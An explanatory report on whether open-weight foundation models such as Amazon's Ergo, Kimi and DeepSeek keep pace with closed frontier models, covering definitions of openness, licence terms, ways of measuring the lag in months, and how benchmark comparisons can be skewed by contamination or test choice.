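# Open and proprietary foundation models: can open releases keep pace with closed frontier labs?

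## What makes a model open, and how open and closed models came to compete

A foundation model is an AI model trained, usually at great expense, on a very large body of text, code or images, which other people then use for many purposes, from answering customers' questions to writing software. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, or proprietary, meaning that the companies keep them on their own machines or those of licensed partners and sell access to them. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, for programming and for agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

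### Weights, tokens and experts

The published numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next, and the weights are the quantities it multiplies by. Text enters and leaves in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At the start of training the weights are random, and so are the predictions. The developer's computers take a passage from the training data, compare the prediction at each position with the token that really follows, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token likelier. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The quantity they drive down is the average

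L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did follow and N is the number of tokens. Perfect prediction would bring L to zero.

Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports a measurement of this kind, which Amazon made on program code it had kept out of training. Ergo scored 0.1559 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's strongest open-weight model, scored 0.1564, in natural logarithms per byte (roughly, per character). Ergo's figure corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for each correct next character. Amazon took it before the last stage of training, in which developers train the model further on examples and on tasks whose results they can check. That stage matters a great deal. Although the two models hardly differ at raw prediction, Amazon (2026) gives the finished Ergo 46.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 63.3 on Terminal-Bench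 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, a computer loads them into memory, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sellers charge by the token. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. At those prices, a job that takes in 200,000 tokens of code and produces 10,000 costs 23 cents.

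Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights, but each token passes through only 55 billion of them, or 5%. Each layer has 256 parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component selects eight of them for each token. One more block in each layer processes every token. The computation per token depends on the 55 billion active weights, but memory must hold all 1.1 trillion because the next token may go to any of the blocks. A model that needs little computation per token can therefore still be far too large for an office computer.

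### Three ways to use a model

Most people use a model through its developer's app or programming interface (API), or through a cloud company that the developer has licensed. The developer sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, a customer can instead buy access from a host, a company that runs such models on its own machines. AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) reports that within two days of Ergo's release, six outside providers were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

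The remaining option is to download the weights and run them oneself, so that no prompt leaves the building. For a model of Ergo's size, this requires expensive hardware. The most compressed official version, with most weights rounded to four bits, takes up 626 gigabytes, compared with 2.22 terabytes for the uncompressed version. The compressed version needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026) from the German site KIberblick.

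### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish more than a model's weights. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a general consensus that an AI system has three key elements: the training data, the code for training and running the model, and the parameters. Developers release these in different combinations and under different terms.

| Degree | Weights | Code to run the model | Training recipe (code and settings) | Data information | Licence |
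|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, e.g. Amazon's Nova | No | No | No | Broad categories | Terms of service only |
| Open-weight with a restricted licence, e.g. Ergo | Yes | Yes | No | Training data not released | Amazon's own, with a use policy and a revenue limit for hosts |
| Open-weight with a permissive licence, e.g. GLM-5.3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Seldom complete | Seldom complete | MIT or similar |
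| Open-source, e.g. OLMo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Free use, study, change and sharing |

The entry for Nova, Amazon's family of closed models, is based on Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. When asked for its five largest sources of licensed data, Amazon named general types of data and one agreement, with the New York Times. Stanford's researchers gave the answer a score of zero.

People often call everything below the first row "open source". The Open Source Initiative has the best claim to settle the term, having maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, and it published a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under version 1.0 of the AI definition, a system is open-source only if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Because people need the right materials to study or modify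 a system, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The older definition for software has ten points, including free redistribution and no discrimination between fields of use. The second point requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Nobody had agreed what that form was for a trained model, and the AI definition is the Initiative's answer.

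People disagree about what makes a model open, chiefly over data. The definition requires a developer to share the training data it legally can, list what others can find or buy, and describe the rest in detail. Critics hold that without the full data nobody can reproduce a model or check its security. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that privacy and copyright law often forbid passing data on, as in medicine, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its original data. The dispute is about what openness is for. Someone who wants to adapt a model can do a great deal with the weights alone, but an auditor needs the data to find out why the model behaves as it does or whether it was trained on a test question.

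Hardly any prominent developer meets even the Initiative's standard. The software organisation Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla prints the ten points for software beside this result, but the data requirement comes from the AI definition. Mozilla chose the sixteen for their prominence, so the finding does not rule out full releases elsewhere. The report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code.

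OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is another such case. When the Initiative's volunteers tested the definition, OLMo passed, along with Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. The Initiative treats these results as a test of the definition and does not certify models. A researcher can search OLMo's training data for a suspicious passage, remove part of the data and retrain the model, but with Ergo can only work from the finished weights.

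### What a licence permits: the case of Ergo

Amazon's licence lets anyone run Ergo, train it further, change it, pass it on and sell it, as long as a copy of the licence goes with it. The main exception, in section 3, applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service business" and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Amazon before it offers Ergo or a customised version of it. AI Founders explain "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to a model so that they control the inputs and receive the outputs.

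The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, regardless of how much it earns from Ergo, as KIberblick points out. A software company with billions in sales can put an Ergo-based support chat into its product and owe Amazon nothing, because the licence exempts use as a component of the licensee's own product. But a group with $50 million in sales that earns a few thousand dollars from an Ergo API needs Amazon's signature. The line between a feature and resold access could be hard to draw for products in which customers write their own prompts and get back more or less what the model produces.

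An acceptable-use policy that applies to everyone forbids deliberately removing the model's safeguards and requires human oversight where the model affects decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. The licence also prohibits using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. It has no rule on whether others may train models on Ergo's output, although many licences and terms of service cover this.

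Ergo falls short of the Initiative's definition in both its terms of use and its released materials. Large hosts must ask permission and some uses are prohibited, so people are not free to use the model for any purpose. Amazon has not released the training data or the training code either (International Business Times Australia, *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, 2026).

Other developers ask for less. The MIT licence, which is common in software, lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* catalogue page lists that licence for a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, alongside NVIDIA's own terms for the download. The NVIDIA (2026) agreement also allows commercial use and altered versions, and NVIDIA makes no claim on the output. GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, does carry a condition for hosts, but according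 to the comparison that AI Founders cite, it applies only from $10 billion in revenue, 500 times Amazon's figure. Because terms can differ between releases from the same developer, a developer's reputation for openness is a poor guide to the licence on a particular model.

It is uncertain how far any of these terms bind in practice. By 2 December, one day after the release, people were already sharing versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in breach of Amazon's policy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recall allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence prohibited. It is also legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights, which is one reason the Initiative's definition does not prescribe a particular licensing mechanism (InfoQ, 2024). The revenue clause is more likely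 to bind than the use policy, because a large host sells in public and has a business to lose.

### From GPT-2 to Ergo

Open release was once ordinary research practice, and the first well-known departure from it was temporary. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Its later flagship models stayed closed. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA in February 2023, and copies leaked onto the public internet within about a week. In July 2024 Meta openly released the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as a match for the best closed models. Chinese labs then took the initiative. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems in written steps before it answers. Özcan and colleagues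 describe it as comparable to the closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in response in August 2025. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time* noted that they were the company's first open weights in more than five years. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Ergo came out four weeks later. Amazon calls it the strongest American open-weight model, though it scores 38 points on the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47.

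### What "keeping pace" can mean

Whether open models keep pace with closed ones is several questions, and Ergo shows that the answers can differ. One question is how open models' best scores compare with the frontier, the highest score that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Open-weight models have lately trailed it by some months. On software tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of training, Amazon measured 65.4 for Ergo, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, but ahead of the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 at 55.3 and Opus 4.8 at 40.8. On the public test DeepSWE, however, Amazon's results put Ergo slightly ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, so the answer to even this question depends on the test.

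Buyers more often want to know which model does a given job well enough for the least money. A model well behind the frontier can be the better purchase if the job is easy, and an expensive model can cost less overall if it succeeds on the first attempt. Amazon reports that Ergo averages $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, against $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It gives no such figures for the closed models in that comparison, so it is unclear whether their higher scores would justify their cost.

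The supply of open models also depends on developers continuing to release them. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a company that builds on Ergo can keep its copy whatever Amazon decides. But permission to run one release does not oblige a developer to publish another, and outsiders who lack the training data and code can improve the old weights but cannot repeat the work that produced them. Open-weight models could match the frontier this year and fall far behind it later simply because the few companies able to train them had stopped releasing them.

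## Measuring how many months open models trail

To estimate how many months open models trail, analysts first choose a scale on which both open and closed models have scores. They then take the leading open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between that model's release and the release of the open model's weights. Most published estimates use some version of this method, but those made in 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of the spread comes from the choices analysts make at each step.

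### One release, worked through

The lag can be calculated from a table published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed by 153 days, or about five months.

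The score gap on 20 April uses a different closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which was the best one available that day. It scored 157.7, six points above Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to nearly eight points, while the lag went from 153 days to 156.

A new closed model immediately widens the score gap but doesn't change the lag, which depends only on when closed models first passed the open leader's score. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model arrives, then drops. Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, scored 148.2, below GPT-5. Judged by K2.5, the lag on 19 April was at least 255 days. The next day, with K2.6 out, it was 153 days. Measuring on the day of a major open release therefore makes open models look closer than they are in most weeks. Epoch avoids this by averaging the lag over every day in a window.

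An open model can also trail by only a few months yet score well below the best closed model. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in mid-June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from an independent testing company. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

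An open model's measured lag depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. It therefore trails Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, by 52 days using the first date and 64 using the second. The later date is more relevant to someone who wants to run the model, but the earlier one is better evidence of what Moonshot was able to build.

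### Putting many tests on one scale

No single test covers the whole period. One hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 scores near zero, and most models have taken only some of the tests anyway. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, uses its simplest form. CAISI (2026) gives each model i an ability θi and each task j a difficulty δj, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be

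p = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose the tasks within each test are equally hard. On the first test, model A solves 50% and model B solves 73%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 for A and about 1 for B, so B is one unit above A. On a second, harder test that A never took, B solves 50% and a newer model C solves 73%. C is therefore one unit above B and two above A. The formula predicts that C would solve about 88% of the first test, which it never took.

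CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 200-point lead roughly triples a model's odds of solving any given task. It scores DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The ECI applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When guessing can earn points, as in multiple choice, Epoch AI first rescales the results so that random guessing scores zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, makes no assumption about how capability grows over time, so release dates don't influence the scores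 used to measure lag.

The formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit. Adding ten to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged. In its October 2025 table, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single ECI score is therefore meaningless on its own, as Epoch AI warns, but differences between scores are meaningful. When the index started, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research non-profit METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. By that conversion, a seven-point gap in late 2025 meant that the best closed model could manage tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open model could.

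Point gaps from different editions of the ECI are hard to compare because each new fit changes the scores. OpenAI's o3 was 5.8 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 table, but the two models were only 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 table. Refitting affects lags in months less, since they depend mainly on the order of the models.

Using a single score also assumes that there is a single ability to measure. On three mathematics tests, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, at 96% to 97% against 92% to 95%. On a test of rewriting command-line programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. The 199-point gap between the two models averages strengths and weaknesses that a buyer may want to look at separately.

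### How four months can go with eight points

Epoch found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and eight ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models came out more than eight months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. It is therefore unclear how open models can trail by eight points but only four months.

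Epoch's estimate of the lag depends partly on how it defines a tie. For each day in the window, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. To judge significance, it draws random samples from its benchmark results, refits the index to each sample and counts how often the open model scores higher. If that happens in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch treats the open model as having plausibly caught up. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag becomes six months.

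The lenient rule is meant to keep tiny score differences from adding months to a model's lag. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 149.94, and GPT-5 has 150.00. Both scores are uncertain by several points, yet under a strict rule GLM-5.1 falls short of GPT-5, and scoring a tenth of a point higher would have cut its lag by months. But the lenient rule also gives models with noisier scores shorter lags, because a wider margin of error lets them count as matching more closed models. The score gap makes no allowance for error, so the average lag and the average score gap describe slightly different comparisons.

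The uneven pace of the frontier explains the rest. The best closed score stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until the middle of November. Gemini 3 Pro then raised it to 153.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro had raised it to 157.7 by 5 March 2026. The score therefore rose almost eight points in less than four months, after three months of little change. Counted from August, the same rise took seven months. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, so an estimate of one should not be used to derive the other.

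### Looking back and looking forward

The 153 days for Kimi K2.6 are a backward-looking lag, which measures how far back one must go to find closed models at the level of the best open one. A company that wants to know how long it must wait for an open equivalent of a current closed model needs the forward-looking lag, which runs from the closed model's release until an open model matches it. On Epoch's figures, this lag was 256 days for GPT-5, 103 days longer than the backward-looking lag for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both fell short of GPT-5 before Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April 2026.

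Data on recent forward-looking lags are incomplete. When Epoch's window closed on 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was still below Gemini 3 Pro, which had been released 191 days earlier. Suppose that half of all gaps take three months to close and the other half take twelve, so the true average is seven and a half months. Of the gaps that closed models opened six months ago, only the quick ones have closed, and their average is three months. A researcher who dates each closed gap by the closed model's release will therefore see the lag shrink towards the present even if the true average has not changed. Dating it by the open model's release removes this bias but answers the backward-looking question instead. It also leaves out anything that closed models can do and no open model has yet matched.

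Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark is relevant only for a period, so it is a mistake to draw one continuous trend. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era they choose benchmarks that mattered at the time, scale the scores so that the best result on each benchmark is 100, and average them. They count the months forward from the closed model that opened the era.

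In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to close that gap, in July 2024. The second era began that September with OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of it in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

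Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. The evidence for a regular halving is thin because it covers only three eras, and the latest figure depends on which model starts the era. They start the latest era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the team's own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. Another reason for caution is that SemiAnalysis still uses Claude Fable 5 from day to day, even though Kimi K3 beats it on the composite.

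### The newest figures

The most recent estimate of general lag is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response estimate across the company's evaluations. On 3 December 2026, the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

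Raschka also gives the lag on the day each set of weights came out. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo, with no steady trend. The lag for R1 depends heavily on the definition. Raschka counts R1 itself as having caught up with o1-preview after 130 days, while SemiAnalysis doesn't count it as caught up until the update, after 8.5 months.

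In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December, the same Kimi model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models may explain some of the change, but the test also changed. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in November so that developers cannot train on most of it.

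Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can handle, as of 1 September and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. If the closed horizon doubles every D months and open models trail by L months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long at any given moment. Mozilla's figures of L = 4.4 and D = 5.5 give a ratio of 1.74, so when a closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks, the best open one should handle tasks of about seven hours.

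Mozilla calls the computation a simplified reproduction. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models, that its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, and that the comparison concerns hosted models. On the Intelligence Index at that date, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. The lag is longer than any of these estimates for someone who must run the model on modest hardware.

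Epoch AI has not published a new general estimate of the lag since May. *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, shows only narrower results since then, including a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla's chart of ECI scores shows a gap of five points on 1 September, smaller than the average of eight earlier in the year, but that figure covers only one day, about five weeks after Kimi K3's weights were due. CAISI's later assessment of Kimi K3, made with the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills and does not estimate a lag in months.

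### Public tests and private ones

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best-known estimate that puts open models much further behind. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out some eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both tested the same weights, so the difference comes from the tests and how each side ran them.

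In CAISI's table of nine benchmarks, the model trailed by a wide margin on three. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 90%, almost the same as the 91% for Opus 4.6.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

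These three tests may largely determine the result. CAISI weights five domains equally, and its nine benchmarks include one for abstract reasoning, one for security and two for software, so the three tests carry half the weight. CAISI built PortBench and the security test, and it had not published a full description of PortBench when it reported the scores. It also estimated DeepSeek's security score from a subset of the tasks.

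CAISI has a reasonable defence, since it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests a political motive and notes that the Intelligence Index shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. This objection concerns the trend and does not refute the eight-month estimate.

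A larger comparison suggests that private tests in general would give about the same figure as CAISI's. It was completed after DeepSeek V4 came out and covers 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, meaning that the test's owner withholds the questions. On most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the score. For each threshold, they measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each was about 4.3 months. The researchers collected about 110 such lags and dated each by the open model's release.

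Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. The two groups of tests have no benchmark in common, which makes it more likely that the shared pattern is real. Counting only Chinese open models changed almost nothing from July 2024 onwards. The lag was longest on tests of reasoning, but all three of those were private, so the study cannot show whether the longer lag came from the subject or from the tests being private.

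The method relies on judgement because a crossing counts only if the models that made it were plausibly the first, and many benchmarks lack scores for some important models. Claude Opus 4.7 initially decided which crossings to accept. The researchers reviewed its decisions and overruled some, always to include a data point it had rejected. They counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, however many thresholds it crossed. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves.

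Several known biases make the lag on private tests look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the ARC puzzles passed through closed developers' interfaces, so closed models may have reached some thresholds early. The first model to pass a threshold has also often had a lucky run, which favours the side with more attempts, usually the closed one. On public tests, open-weight developers may have tuned their models more closely to the questions, which would make the lag look too short. Epoch mentions this as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too low.

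These biases could explain part of the difference between public and private tests, but are unlikely to explain all of it, since CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on processors it rented itself, with the recommended settings, and still found a lag of eight months. Someone who plans to give a model unfamiliar work should expect a lag closer to the private figure. The researchers speculate that the lag is even longer in ordinary work, because closed developers see more of what paying customers do.

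| Estimate | Period or date | Scale or tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Public and non-public tests in five domains | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | First half of 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
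| Study of 17 benchmarks | First half of 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Closed models of late 2025 | Four tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 months, forward-looking |
| Mozilla | 1 September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |

### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Developers have their models before release, and they withhold some for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch's table lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no ECI score for it.

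Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If the model behind Claude Fable 5 finished in mid-February 2026, which they assume for the sake of argument, it waited 114 days. Counted from that point, Ergo's lag at release would be 289 days instead of 175. But Amazon must also have finished training Ergo some time before it published the weights, so a fair comparison would move both dates. The lag between public releases understates the gap only if closed developers hold their models back for longer than open ones do, and outsiders seldom know either figure. This doesn't matter to buyers, who can't buy an unreleased model, but it makes the public lag an incomplete guide for a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

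### The line that reached zero on 3 December

In mid-2026, a chart circulated on social media showing that open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a straight line through the points and projected that the lag would reach zero around the date in the title. It jokingly advised readers to cash in their pensions and move to a remote island.

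Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across them stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, which leaves little room for the lag to fall further. On most of the other tests the lag had grown moderately. *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, a response to the original chart, replotted the lag with ECI scores and got a different curve, without the collapse at the end.

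On 3 December, Raschka's count for the best open model was 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the closed leaders on the Intelligence Index, on which the original chart was based.

Even with a better scale, the line would have been a poor forecast. Extended for another six months, it would have fallen below zero, meaning that open models would reach each new level well before any closed model. Nothing in the earlier data supports that, since open models were always catching up. The result also depends on where the series ends, because the lag drops on the day an open model is released and then climbs again.

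Extrapolating from newer figures would be the same mistake. Mozilla estimates that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months and take the lead in the summer of 2027. But the study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag has been growing since January 2025, and if that trend continued, open models would never catch up.

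## Checking whether a benchmark comparison is fair

Nobody can judge a language model by inspecting its weights, so a developer without a reputation needs a shared benchmark to demonstrate quality. When a little-known company publishes a score on the same test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, buyers can compare the models regardless of brand. But because high scores win customers, vendors also have an incentive to game the test. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) reports that vendors gamed an older industry benchmark, TPC-C, until it was almost irrelevant, but still calls benchmarks the least bad way to compare models.

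Training for a particular test can greatly raise a model's score on it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same number of examples but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous answers from two models. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena's prompts, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit, so a customer with different work would have gained almost nothing from the extra Arena data.

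### Who ran the test, and who had seen the questions

A model can score higher on a benchmark if its training data contains the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers collect text from the public web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are available. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such contamination in a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced details of some original solutions. Given only one problem's identification number, Gemini produced the exact change and its line numbers. All of these models are closed, so contamination is not limited to open models, but the test does not show whether open or closed models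 gain more from it.

Private questions prevent this kind of leak, but they offer less protection against a developer who trains heavily on tasks of the same type.

Amazon's tables for Ergo show how much the choice of test can matter. Two of the four tests, DeepSWE and FrontierSWE v2, are public. Amazon built the other two itself and kept their data out of training.

| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierSWE v2 | AI SWE (held out) | Ultra Long Horizon (held out) |
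|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 29.3 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 31.5 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 69.5 | 30.2* | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 69.9* | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 62.3* | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 65.5* | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 69.2 | 9.3 | 55.3 | 7.3 |

*From an independently run leaderboard. Amazon ran the rest.

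On DeepSWE, Kimi and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5. On AI SWE, which consists of engineering tasks from Amazon's businesses, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 27 points and Ergo by 20. This fits the finding, from the study of 17 benchmarks, that open models lag further behind in time on private tests. These results don't establish that the open developers trained for DeepSWE, because FrontierSWE v2 is also public, and the current closed models score about twice as high on it as the open ones. Of the nine public tests that Amazon reports, DeepSWE is the only one on which an open model beats every closed one. On four of the others, the best closed model leads by more than 25 points. DeepSWE may have become too easy to separate strong models. All seven models in the table score between 69 and 78 on it, including GPT-5.5, which is far behind the newer closed models on the other three tests.

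Amazon ran the held-out tests and sells Ergo, one of the models tested, so some of its results deserve more trust than others. Ergo's seven-point lead over Kimi on AI SWE is the least convincing. Amazon knows its own code and could have trained Ergo on similar work without including any test tasks, and outsiders cannot rerun the test. The large lead of Opus 5.5 and Astra over Ergo is more credible because Amazon had no evident reason to exaggerate it, but it applies only to the kind of engineering Amazon does.

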